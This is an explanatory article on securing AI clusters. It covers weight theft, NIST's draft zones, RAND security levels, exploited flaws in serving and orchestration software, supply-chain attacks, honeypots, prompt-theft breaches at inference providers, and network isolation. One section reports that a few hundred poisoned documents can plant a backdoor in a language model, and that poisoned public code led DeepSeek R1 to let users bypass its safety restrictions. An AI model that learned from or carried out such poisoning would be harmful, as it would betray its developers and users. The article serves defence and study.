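# Securing AI training and inference infrastructure: isolation, data transfer and delayed patching

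## The parts of an AI cluster and what it means to compromise one

AI infrastructure security is the protection of the computers that train and run AI models against theft, tampering and disruption. Most of its methods come from ordinary computer security, but what it protects is unusual. A trained large language model is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, plus a short description of how they fit together. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Copying the weights is cheap, however, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

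The weights are stored in clusters, which are large groups of servers connected by a fast network so that they work almost like a single computer. Accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), do most of the work in a cluster. They perform the arithmetic for training and for inference (using a finished model to answer requests). The biggest clusters contain hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

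### From training data to inference server

Preprocessing machines take in text, images, audio and video from outside and turn them into tokens, the numbered fragments that a language model takes as input. These machines hold no weights, so an attacker can't steal the model from them, but can alter the training data to change what the model will learn.

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and at each step the accelerators compute a correction for every weight. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that during this work the weights and corrections are held in memory that the accelerators can access very quickly. They are readable there because a chip needs the actual numbers to calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces the number of people and programs that can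 read them by processing data inside hardware that shields it from the machine's operating system and operators.

A large model's weights don't fit on one accelerator, so they are split across several. Suppose a model has one trillion weights at two bytes each, and each accelerator has 100 gigabytes available for them. The weights take up two terabytes, so one copy fills 20 accelerators, and an intruder on a server with eight of them can read two-fifths of the model. Splitting the weights gives only limited protection, because accelerators constantly exchange data and a patient intruder may see more than one server's share.

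Checkpoints remove even this obstacle, because they put in one place the weights that accelerator memory keeps in pieces. Hardware in a cluster of this size fails daily and sometimes hourly, as Guo and Tomlinson observe, and a single failed server can halt a run that has lasted weeks. Training software therefore saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, which contains the weights and the bookkeeping data needed to resume. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) calls a checkpoint "a portable copy of the model". Every storage server that keeps an unencrypted checkpoint holds readable weights. Encryption limits access to those who can use the key, but every training server that may have to resume the run needs some way to get the data decrypted.

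When training ends, the developer moves the final weights into a weight store, from which other machines fetch them. RAND counts five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each environment loads readable weights into accelerator memory, and in the last one the accelerators don't belong to the developer.

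An inference server is the software that loads the model and uses it to answer requests. The machine it runs on must keep the weights loaded continuously, because the accelerators read them again for each token they produce. The gateway in front of the server receives customers' requests and passes them on. It doesn't need the weights, but it has access to every request and response.

### The four zones of NIST's draft

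Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which NIST numbers SP 800-239 and published on 27 July 2026, arranges these machines in four zones:

- The computing zone contains the accelerators and the networks between them. Preprocessing, training and inference happen here.
- The data storage zone keeps training data, checkpoints and finished weights.
- The access zone connects the cluster to the outside. It includes the gateway for requests and the data transfer nodes, machines that move large datasets in and out.
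- The management zone is where administrators configure servers, schedule jobs, control identities and watch for attacks.

Weights should be readable only in the computing zone and, unless they are encrypted there, the storage zone. The other two zones are no less important. The management zone has access to every server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that can restart the server, replace its low-level software and decide how it boots. An attacker who controls the BMCs does not yet have the weights but can use the BMCs to get into the servers that hold them.

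Guo and Tomlinson group machines by purpose, so their storage zone contains both pages scraped from the public web and the finished weights, which need very different protection. They say it is very important to set separate requirements for raw data, intermediate data and models, but the draft does not set them.

The zones come from earlier NIST work on high-performance computing, the field of scientific supercomputers. The draft's premise is that AI clusters resemble supercomputers closely enough for the same threat analysis to apply, with corrections. Both do run a single enormous job in parallel across thousands of processors, but the security problems lie in the differences that make the corrections necessary.

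Supercomputers for physics simulations typically calculate with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while AI accelerators use 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit numbers to save time and power. Smaller numbers also mean a thief has less data to copy, since the two-terabyte model imagined above would take up one terabyte in an 8-bit format. Supercomputers rely on file systems built for parallel access, whereas AI data centers keep most of their bulk data in object storage, which is simpler and cheaper and scales to exabytes. Several customers may share an AI cluster, and sometimes a single accelerator. If nobody clears the chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the previous one's data.

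An AI data center differs most from a supercomputer in its access zone. A supercomputer admits authenticated users and administrators, who log in to run jobs. An AI data center that offers a public service accepts text from unknown users at all hours, and some models retrieve documents from outside systems while generating an answer. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that an AI data center's access zone is riskier than a supercomputer's and that its management zone has more to monitor. They do not cover the building, staff, supply chain, or power and cooling controls, which NIST is addressing separately.

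### Three kinds of compromise

To compromise a system is to defeat one of three properties that its owner relies on. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply the standard definitions to AI:

- Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. An attacker who copies the weights has broken it, even if the model goes on running exactly as before.
- Integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and free of tampering. An attacker who alters the weights, or the data from which the model learns them, has broken it.
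- Availability means that the system works when its users need it. An attacker who halts a training run has broken it.

The attacks differ considerably in what they require. To copy the weights, an attacker has to gain access to them and then get terabytes of data out of the building. IAPS considers this size an advantage for the defence, because nobody can memorise the weights or pass them on in conversation, the way an employee could with an idea for a better algorithm.

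Tampering with a model can require very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research from the AI company Anthropic, which found that 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase switches on. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights. It is plausible that it also holds for models many times larger, but that is an extrapolation. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which was trained on them, afterwards allowed users to bypass its safety restrictions. According to Banerjee and Aarne, he needed no access to DeepSeek's machines.

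The amount of work lost when an attacker halts a training run depends on its checkpoints. If a run on 20,000 accelerators saves its state every hour, an attacker who only stops it destroys at most 20,000 accelerator-hours of work, and restarting takes the developer some additional time. If the attacker also deletes every checkpoint thirty days into the run, the loss is 14.4 million accelerator-hours.

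So a defence against one kind of compromise may do nothing against another. An egress limit, which caps how much data per second can leave a protected zone, may stretch the theft of two terabytes from hours to months. It does not stop the 250 poisoned documents, which travel in the opposite direction and total at most about three megabytes. Encrypting stored checkpoints prevents a thief who takes the disks from reading them, but an attacker can delete the checkpoints without reading them. A digital signature reveals any change made to a file after the developer signed it, but a model trained on poisoned data would still carry a valid signature.

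These goals sometimes conflict. Spare copies of a checkpoint protect against deletion but give a thief more places to steal it from, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes to the weights. At its highest security level, RAND would have staff refuse to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault in the live service. Other measures serve all three goals. For example, keeping intruders off the storage servers prevents them from copying, altering or deleting the data there.

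Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity is the neglected one of the three. Theft has had a detailed framework since RAND's report, and companies already have a commercial incentive to protect availability, because an outage immediately loses them revenue. But the same incentive makes it harder to justify stopping machines deliberately. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack and recovering from it. The same pressure affects the decision to take a server down to repair a known flaw.

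### Vulnerabilities, patches and firmware

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system's owner has not allowed. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. People also call a single entry a CVE, and each entry is labelled with the year and a serial number. A zero-day is a vulnerability that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has found or mitigated, so the vendor has had zero days to deal with it.

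A flaw with a CVE entry may have no patch, and a patch protects only the systems on which it is installed. RAND separates four situations, in rising order of difficulty for the attacker: using a flaw that has a patch the victim has not installed, using a reported flaw with no complete patch, finding a zero-day, and having a steady supply of zero-days. One flaw can pass through several of these. Heartbleed, a bug in software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, became public in 2014. Attackers had reportedly used it as a zero-day for months before that, and it remained useful to them long afterwards because so many systems were not patched. Serious attackers also use the easiest route. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, and a patch for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

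Firmware is software stored in a device's own chips that starts and controls the hardware beneath the operating system. BMCs, network cards, storage controllers and accelerators all have it, and like other software, it has vulnerabilities and needs patches. Guo and Tomlinson count threats to firmware among the most serious that an AI data center faces. Malicious code in firmware runs with high privileges, out of view of many security tools, and can survive a complete reinstall of the operating system.

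### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the vocabulary in which people now discuss the protection of AI models goes back to RAND's report of 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and drew up a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
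- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks, such as extracting a model through its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, including eavesdropping
- physical access, up to armed break-in and military takeover
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, meaning bribes, extortion and planted employees

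RAND listed an attack vector if there was evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them reported cases that had never become public.

RAND then defined five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5). Strictly, the categories classify operations, so a skilled criminal group that launches a generic attack indiscriminately across the internet is running an OC1 or OC2 operation, even if it is capable of more. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector would be for each class against an average technology company. They rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for at least one of the two higher classes, so a company that considers only criminals and insiders could overlook all eight.

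Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection that a system needs against the class of the same number.

| Level | Operations it should withstand | Examples of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Multifactor login; best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks of moderate effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; outside security reviews |
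| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Hardware-enforced limits on output rate; confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

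RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach and expected that achieving it would require help from the national security community. The experts agreed closely on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but hardly at all on those for the highest levels. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The feasibility ratings are also, as RAND says, a rough consensus and not a measurement. Nobody has published a test of the upper levels against the attackers they are meant to thwart, so they are best treated as informed judgement about what might suffice.

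The 2024 framework covers only the theft of weights, which is easy to forget when "SL4" is used as shorthand for "very secure". RAND deliberately excluded the poisoning of training data and left integrity and availability for others to address. Many of the framework's measures would also hinder a saboteur, but meeting a level does not guarantee protection against sabotage. A later RAND report applies the five levels to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress, which is harder to contain because it is spread over code, documents and people's heads. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) uses SL5 for a facility that should resist manipulation of models as well as theft.

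### Where standards stand

RAND did not intend its security levels as a standard, and a developer cannot hire an auditor to certify SL3 as a company can for ordinary information security. Guo and Tomlinson state that established standards, guidelines and best practices specifically for AI data centers are lacking, and IAPS says the same.

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published a gap analysis of the security standards that companies use most, including NIST's general catalogue of controls (SP 800-53), the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the audit scheme SOC 2. It examined how well they fit a data center that has one owner and is used only to train frontier models. The analysis found that the standards work well in the settings they were designed for but fit AI training badly, mostly because of the architecture of training clusters. Conventional practice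 is to inspect traffic at the boundary of a network and between its segments. In a training cluster, nearly all the traffic runs between accelerators, at speeds that ordinary inspection tools may be unable to follow, and the accelerator network has no points at which to install them. The standards also don't classify a checkpoint as a critical asset, although it is a complete copy of the model. The analysis also finds gaps in physical security and in the protection of management networks, firmware and suppliers.

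For now, it recommends starting from the strictest set of controls in NIST's catalogue and writing an overlay, a supplement that adapts general controls to a particular kind of system. Operators should treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and isolate the network that leads to the baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Until an overlay exists, operators either run an AI cluster like any other data center or invent their own controls.

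In June 2026 the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 033, a specification of security requirements for platforms that host AI, so the statement that no standard exists is no longer quite accurate. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the specification forbids remote access to root accounts, which have unlimited rights on a machine. It also calls for isolation between users who share an accelerator and for the recovery of training after an attack. Together, these requirements address all three kinds of compromise. However, the specification is not specific to data centers, since it also covers small installations at the edge of a network, and it is too new to count as established practice. In May, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first version of requirements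 for RAND's highest security level, including a design for the network.

NIST (2025) released a preliminary profile that adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI, and is working on overlays of SP 800-53 for AI systems. At a workshop NIST (2026) held on 22 and 23 July, speakers presented a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from NIST's AI center for a data-center standard. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its incident response guide to address attacks on AI systems. The revision would help establish the common vocabulary for AI incidents recommended in the gap analysis.

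SP 800-239 is still a draft. The comment period closed on 25 September 2026, and no revised or final version appears to have been released by early October. In late August, the publication history for Guo and Tomlinson listed only the July text. Even the final version will be an analysis with basic recommendations, and NIST plans to build guidelines on it later. Private companies will be free to ignore it, though that may be difficult in practice. A law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, points out that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, began as guidance and ended up in federal contracts.

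## Where attackers get in: serving software, orchestration and firmware

Developers of AI software often leave access control to whoever installs it. They assume a trusted network, where everyone who can reach a machine is allowed to use it. This is reasonable in a research laboratory, where a firewall keeps strangers out and a password on every internal service would slow people down. But when someone connects the same software to the internet, nothing checks who is sending requests.

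### Ray and Ollama

Ray is an open-source orchestration system, meaning it divides a large computation into jobs and distributes them across a cluster's servers. It is designed to run whatever code its users send. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) points out that Ray's documentation describes the cluster dashboard as unauthenticated by design and reliant on the operator's firewall for protection.

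Ollama, a popular program for running openly published models on one's own hardware, is safer by default because it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. But anyone who wants to share it with colleagues will follow the documentation and open it, without a password, to every network the machine is connected to. Hammouchi and Lenzini therefore call exposure "the predictable default outcome" of such a design rather than blaming carelessness alone.

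Probllama (CVE-2024-37032), a 2024 vulnerability in Ollama, let attackers write files outside the model folder because Ollama did not properly check file paths in data it received when downloading a model. This would have been hard to exploit from outside on a private computer, but on a server that accepted connections from anywhere, it could give a stranger full control. Ollama's developers fixed the path check in version 0.1.34, but the fix did not add a login.

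### How much is exposed

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, counted AI services that can be reached from the public internet. They searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services, for the typical port numbers, page titles and response headers of 15 AI programs. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, nearly half of them Ollama. The number of separate machines is smaller, since 6,206 of the services belonged to a single domain and shared two internet addresses.

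About 41 percent of the services used unencrypted HTTP, so anyone with access to the connection could read or change the prompts and answers.

To test authentication, the researchers sent requests without login details to a sample of each program's services. Of 384 Ollama services, 309 (80 percent) answered, compared with 10 of 362 (3 percent) for vLLM, an inference server designed for heavy traffic. Weighting each program's rate by its number of services gives an estimate that roughly 133,000 of the 312,000 services that the test covered (43 percent) would answer without a login. Ollama accounts for 94 percent of those. Missing logins are therefore mostly a problem with Ollama and its defaults, while missing encryption is more widespread.

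Services that answer requests don't always allow full access. In the Ollama sample, 75 percent of services listed their models on request and 57 percent responded to requests for text, but only 28 percent responded to the command that deletes a model. Most of these installations run models that anyone can download, so the weights are not worth stealing. The owners risk losing computing time, private prompts and any passwords stored on the same machine.

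### What reaches an exposed server

Scans can find exposed services but don't show who tries to get into them. To study that, researchers use honeypots, which are decoy systems with no legitimate users, so any contact is suspicious. Hammouchi and Lenzini built InferD, a honeypot that imitates 14 AI services, including Ollama, vLLM and the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs.

InferD is a decoy AI service. Such decoys are difficult to build because visitors expect a working model, but a real one would be expensive to run and attackers could misuse it. InferD contains no model and replies with prewritten answers, varying a few details so that repeated requests don't get identical replies. It records the actions each visitor attempts but doesn't carry them out. As a second safeguard, the operating system blocks every new outgoing connection, so attackers could not exploit a bug in the decoy to attack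 others.

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD, a decoy that looks like Ollama, on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, though nobody had advertised the address. The server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Most were reconnaissance. The start page or the list of models was all that 64 percent of requests asked for, and 71 percent of the sources sent only one request. Recognised scanning services made up a substantial share of the sources. Visitors who asked for a particular model mostly wanted small open ones such as Llama 3 and Mistral, but a decoy that looks like Ollama will attract people who want such models.

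InferD also offered fake credentials to see whether anyone would steal and use them, and nobody did. This is weak evidence that such theft is rare, because the credentials were not planted where thieves would look. A skilled attacker can also recognise InferD as a decoy by asking a question that requires reasoning, or by noticing that the supposed language model answers in milliseconds. Hammouchi and Lenzini treat the deployment as a test of InferD and make no claims about the internet as a whole.

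The security company GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 sessions in two campaigns against AI services in January 2026, according to FIR Risk's *INTEL-3*. One campaign exploited flaws that make a server send requests on an attacker's behalf, and the other systematically catalogued which services were reachable.

### Orchestration: ShadowRay

In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which attackers had been taking over exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023. They exploited CVE-2023-48022, a missing authentication check that lets anyone who can reach the job submission interface run code on the cluster. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on them and collected database passwords, private login keys and access tokens for other AI services.

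For a long time there was no patch because Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability. It argued that Ray is supposed to run submitted code and that operators must keep it inside a controlled network. Both points are true, but because the entry was disputed, some security scanners did not report it, and operators who relied on them did not learn that they were exposed. Ray's developers added token authentication in version 2.52, in late 2025, but operators have to switch it on. The main protection is still to keep the interface off public networks.

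Hou and colleagues found only 365 Ray services in their scan, but this count is a poor guide to how many clusters the ShadowRay campaign could have reached. They searched for Ray Serve, the component that answers requests to a model, and not for the dashboard that ShadowRay's attackers used.

Orchestration is a valuable target because an intruder who can submit jobs does not need to break into individual servers. The system will deliver the intruder's code to them, including any servers with readable weights in memory.

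### Container isolation: the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Cloud providers usually run customers' jobs in containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine, but all containers on a server share the same operating system kernel. Sharing a kernel makes containers faster to start than virtual machines but easier to escape from. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the accelerators, has to run with high privileges on the host while handling container images that customers supply.

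In September 2024 NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0132, which the cloud-security company Wiz had reported. It was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which software checks something and then uses it a moment later, when it may have changed. A malicious container image could exploit that gap to gain access to the host's file system. If four customers each rented two of a server's eight accelerators, one of them could read the other three's files and take over the server. Wiz estimated that about a third of cloud environments ran a vulnerable version.

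The fix, version 1.16.2, was incomplete. In February 2025, NVIDIA closed a bypass, tracked as CVE-2025-23359, with version 1.17.4. Operators who had installed the first patch immediately were still vulnerable for four and a half months, while their records would have shown the problem as solved.

A different flaw, CVE-2025-23266, followed in July 2025. A privileged helper program accepted unsafe settings from the container image, which again let attackers take control of the host. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8. In all three cases, the toolkit trusted input from the customer. Wiz recommended that providers not rely on containers alone to separate customers, and that they add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine for each customer.

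### Inference servers: Triton and vLLM

The inference server behind a public service has to treat every part of every request as potentially hostile, including parts that look like internal technical details, even when a gateway has checked the sender's account.

In August 2025, Wiz disclosed a chain of three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). An error message revealed the name of a memory area that only the server itself should use. Triton then accepted that name from outside as if it came from a legitimate user, which allowed access to the memory. Together, the flaws could let an unauthenticated attacker take control of the server, then steal the model, alter its answers or move further into the network. NVIDIA fixed the chain in release 25.07. The leaked name would have been nearly harmless alone, so ranking flaws by individual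 severity can understate the danger.

CVE-2026-22778 was a flaw in how vLLM handled video. Last Week in AI Security (2026), a weekly digest, describes it as critical because a malicious video link could give an attacker control of the server. The vLLM project fixed it in version 0.14.1. Models that accept images and video need decoders, which are large, complicated programs with a long history of memory errors, so an operator who adds video to a text service also adds the decoder's flaws.

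The digest's claim that the flaw affects millions of AI servers is hard to verify. Hou and colleagues found 6,077 publicly identifiable vLLM services a year earlier. Many more certainly run behind gateways, where scanners can't detect them, but a gateway that forwards users' links also forwards malicious ones.

Hammouchi and Lenzini included another vLLM weakness in their decoy. Vulnerable versions deserialise a field in certain requests, meaning they rebuild a program object from the data they receive. In some formats, the data can contain instructions that run during the rebuilding. Some model files pose the same risk.

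### Firmware: the baseboard management controller

The BMC sits beneath all this software and can control a server even when its operating system is switched off. Many server manufacturers base their BMC firmware on MegaRAC, a product of the company AMI, so a flaw in MegaRAC can affect machines from several brands.

The firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in March 2025. It is an authentication bypass with a severity score of 10 out of 10. An attacker who can reach the BMC can obtain administrator rights without a password and use them to damage the hardware permanently. A separate management network makes the BMC harder to reach, but some risk remains because the server's own operating system may have an internal connection to the BMC. An attacker who has already taken over the operating system could use this connection to plant malicious firmware.

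AMI published a fix in the same month, but each manufacturer had to adapt it to its own machines and release new firmware before operators could update their servers, one at a time. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks, the first BMC flaw to appear there. The entry doesn't identify victims, so it is not evidence that anyone used the flaw against an AI cluster.

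### Supply-chain compromise: LiteLLM

In the cases so far, attackers exploited accidental flaws in software. In a supply-chain compromise, they insert malicious code into the software before its users install it. LiteLLM is a gateway that lets a program use more than 100 models from different companies through a single interface. It was an attractive target because it has to store the access keys for those companies.

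In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP put a credential-stealing program into builds of LiteLLM and of Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) reports that the program sent out secrets for Amazon's cloud service AWS and the code-hosting site GitHub, which gave access to the AI systems those secrets unlocked. Help Net Security reported the compromised LiteLLM packages on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. On 30 April attackers compromised two versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, according to Last Week in AI Security. The method therefore threatens training machines as well as gateways such as LiteLLM.

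Firewalls and logins give little protection here because the operator installs the malicious code voluntarily, and it runs with the same rights as the rest of the program. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing the AI Agent* that a compromised gateway library can put such code "into the path of every request". Installing updates quickly closes known flaws but may also bring in the malicious version sooner.

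Lee lists three countermeasures: an inventory of all software components, digital signatures and reproducible builds. An inventory helps an operator find affected machines after a warning. A signature doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the publisher's signing process. Reproducible builds let outsiders compile the public source code and compare the result with the published package. This reveals code added during the build, but not malicious code already in the source.

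Attackers also target unaltered copies of LiteLLM. InferD's imitation of the gateway received 601 requests from three sources that tried to misuse a legitimate feature, which tests the connection to an outside tool and can start a program to do so. The code in the requests would have searched about 80 named settings on the server for credentials, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS, and then used the server's cloud identity to look for more. A second version with more functions appeared three days later, so somebody was still developing the code. Hammouchi and Lenzini could not tell whether one operator was behind all three sources.

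The stolen credentials would have travelled back inside the normal reply to the request. A monitor for unusual outgoing connections would not have detected the theft, because the reply used no additional connection. A limit on data volume would not have helped much either, since a few hundred keys take up less space than a photograph.

### The inference-provider breaches of autumn 2026

Many companies that use AI models send their requests to a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many inference providers. The customer has to trust the router and every provider it might use, often without knowing who those providers are.

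The industrial security company Dragos tested this trust in an experiment led by its chief research officer, HD Moore. Between July and November 2026, his team sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web links and fake AWS keys, which Moore (2026) calls canary tokens in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Each token appeared in only one prompt, so any attempt to use it proved that someone or something had read that prompt and showed where the prompt had been sent.

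The most serious result was evidence of intruders at three providers. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July, but none of the three providers knew about the intrusions until the researchers told them. In the largest case, the thief obtained a couple of hundred keys, all from requests to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Every request sent in those periods was stolen, including some that the provider had rejected before any model processed them. This suggests that the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the provider's network and did not need access to the model.

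Within hours, the thief tried some of the keys, which belonged to empty bait accounts, and made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with them. Dragos concludes that the thief almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because providers processed them alongside the bait. The inference is strong, but the experiment could track only its own secrets.

Other prompts leaked without anyone exploiting a vulnerability, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Sellers on a marketplace for AI services offered models at very low prices, turned on the standard logging function and read what customers sent. One seller, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in.

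The experiment also tested zero data retention, a setting under which a provider promises not to store prompts and answers after processing them. An unnamed Chinese AI company opened the secret links from more than half of the seeded prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked with this setting or with an instruction not to collect data. An opened link proves that a system processed the prompt in an unexpected way, but it doesn't by itself prove that anyone kept the prompt. Stronger evidence of storage came from a link that appeared in a Chinese workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. The team had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy, according to The Hacker News.

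OpenRouter responded on 22 November with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), which announces that the company removed three providers from its platform and took 125 endpoints off its zero-data-retention list. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter took some endpoints off the list only as a precaution, so the figure doesn't mean 125 breaches. The company found no intrusion into its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing and wants proof from providers before it restores an endpoint to the list.

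Reports disagree about which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita. All three published incident notices, and OpenRouter links to them, but it does not say that it removed these providers. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* also finds no confirmed connection. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had still not named the providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

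Each notice describes a different cause. According to ENTER.CO's summary, an AI coding agent at Together AI exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. At Phala, an attacker compromised a server that processed requests for a DeepSeek model. At Novita, a configuration error, not an intruder, sent some customers' requests to the model's developer, MiniMax, for more than five months. Encrypting stored prompts might have helped at Together AI if the exposed credential did not also give access to the key, but it would not have prevented the misrouting at Novita.

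### Stolen computing time and the question of stolen weights

The theft of prompts and credentials is therefore well documented, and so is the theft of computing time. In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitHub as a test. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that strangers tried the key within minutes and about 40 days later sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days, apparently to run a commercial sexual roleplay service at Permiso's expense. By 2026 this had become an organised trade. Lee cites Pillar Security honeypots that recorded about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days, part of an operation that resold access to other people's models.

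None of the incidents described here is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's closed weights. Some intruders may well have been able to copy a model, for example on a Ray cluster, but that does not show that they did. The best-known public leaks came through people outside the company who had received the weights legitimately, rather than through break-ins at the developer's cluster. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had given it to approved researchers. In 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model that the customer had early access to.

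Competitors can also imitate a model without its weights through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Lee reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill Claude. The resulting model is a different one with some of Claude's abilities, and the original weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

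The lack of a confirmed model theft is limited reassurance, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to disclose it. Dragos could detect stolen prompts because the thief had to contact AWS to use the keys in them, but someone with a stolen model can run it on private hardware without contacting anyone.

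## Isolating a cluster from outside networks

An operator can protect a cluster from strangers by checking everyone who connects to it, or by not connecting it to outside networks at all. People describe several arrangements between these extremes as "isolated", but they differ in what can still cross the cluster's boundary.

### Four degrees of isolation

| Degree | What can still cross the boundary | What a remote attacker needs |
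|---|---|---|
| Filtered connection | Permitted traffic to and from outside networks | A permitted path or a flaw in the filter |
| Separate network segment | Traffic to and from selected internal networks | Control of a machine on one of those networks |
| One-way hardware link (data diode) | Data in one direction only | Inward link: an attack that needs no reply. Outward link: help from inside |
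| Air gap | Nothing over a network | A person, storage device or tampered component that crosses the gap |

A filtered connection can use a firewall, which allows or blocks traffic according to rules, or a proxy, which fetches outside data for machines that have no direct route. A segment is a part of a network whose traffic to other parts must pass through a few controlled points. Firewalls, proxies and most segments depend on software settings, so one mistaken rule can let through traffic they should block.

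A data diode uses hardware to restrict data to one direction. In the usual optical design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light detector, so no command can make data flow backwards. This complicates ordinary communication, because most internet software relies on the receiver to confirm what has arrived. Operators therefore put a relay computer on each side, and the sending relay repeats data or adds redundancy in case some of it gets lost.

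The protection a diode provides depends on its direction. An inward-pointing diode lets the cluster receive data and stops the weights from leaving by that route, but poisoned training data can still come in. An outward-pointing diode lets the cluster send security logs to a monitoring team and stops anyone from sending commands back, but a malicious program inside could send the weights out with the logs. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions make a two-way connection, although the operator can inspect each direction separately.

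Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 1)* defines an air-gapped network as one that is physically isolated from any unsecured network, so hundreds of connected servers can be air-gapped together. A single infected server could then endanger all the others.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Most clusters have one path to outside networks for users and others for logins, updates and maintenance. An attacker needs only one of these, so the most open path limits how isolated the cluster is.

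A private cloud, which a company runs on its own hardware for its own staff, has a filtered connection to the internet if staff log in through an identity service there. The company may still call the cloud isolated because the public can't use it. Anyone who takes over the identity service can create valid logins, and if the service fails, nobody can log in. Security products often create similar dependencies. Most of those made for AI rely on outside servers for licence checks, policy updates and information about new threats, according to F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks*. F5 sells security products and benefits from this claim, but an operator can test it by disconnecting the cluster and seeing what stops working.

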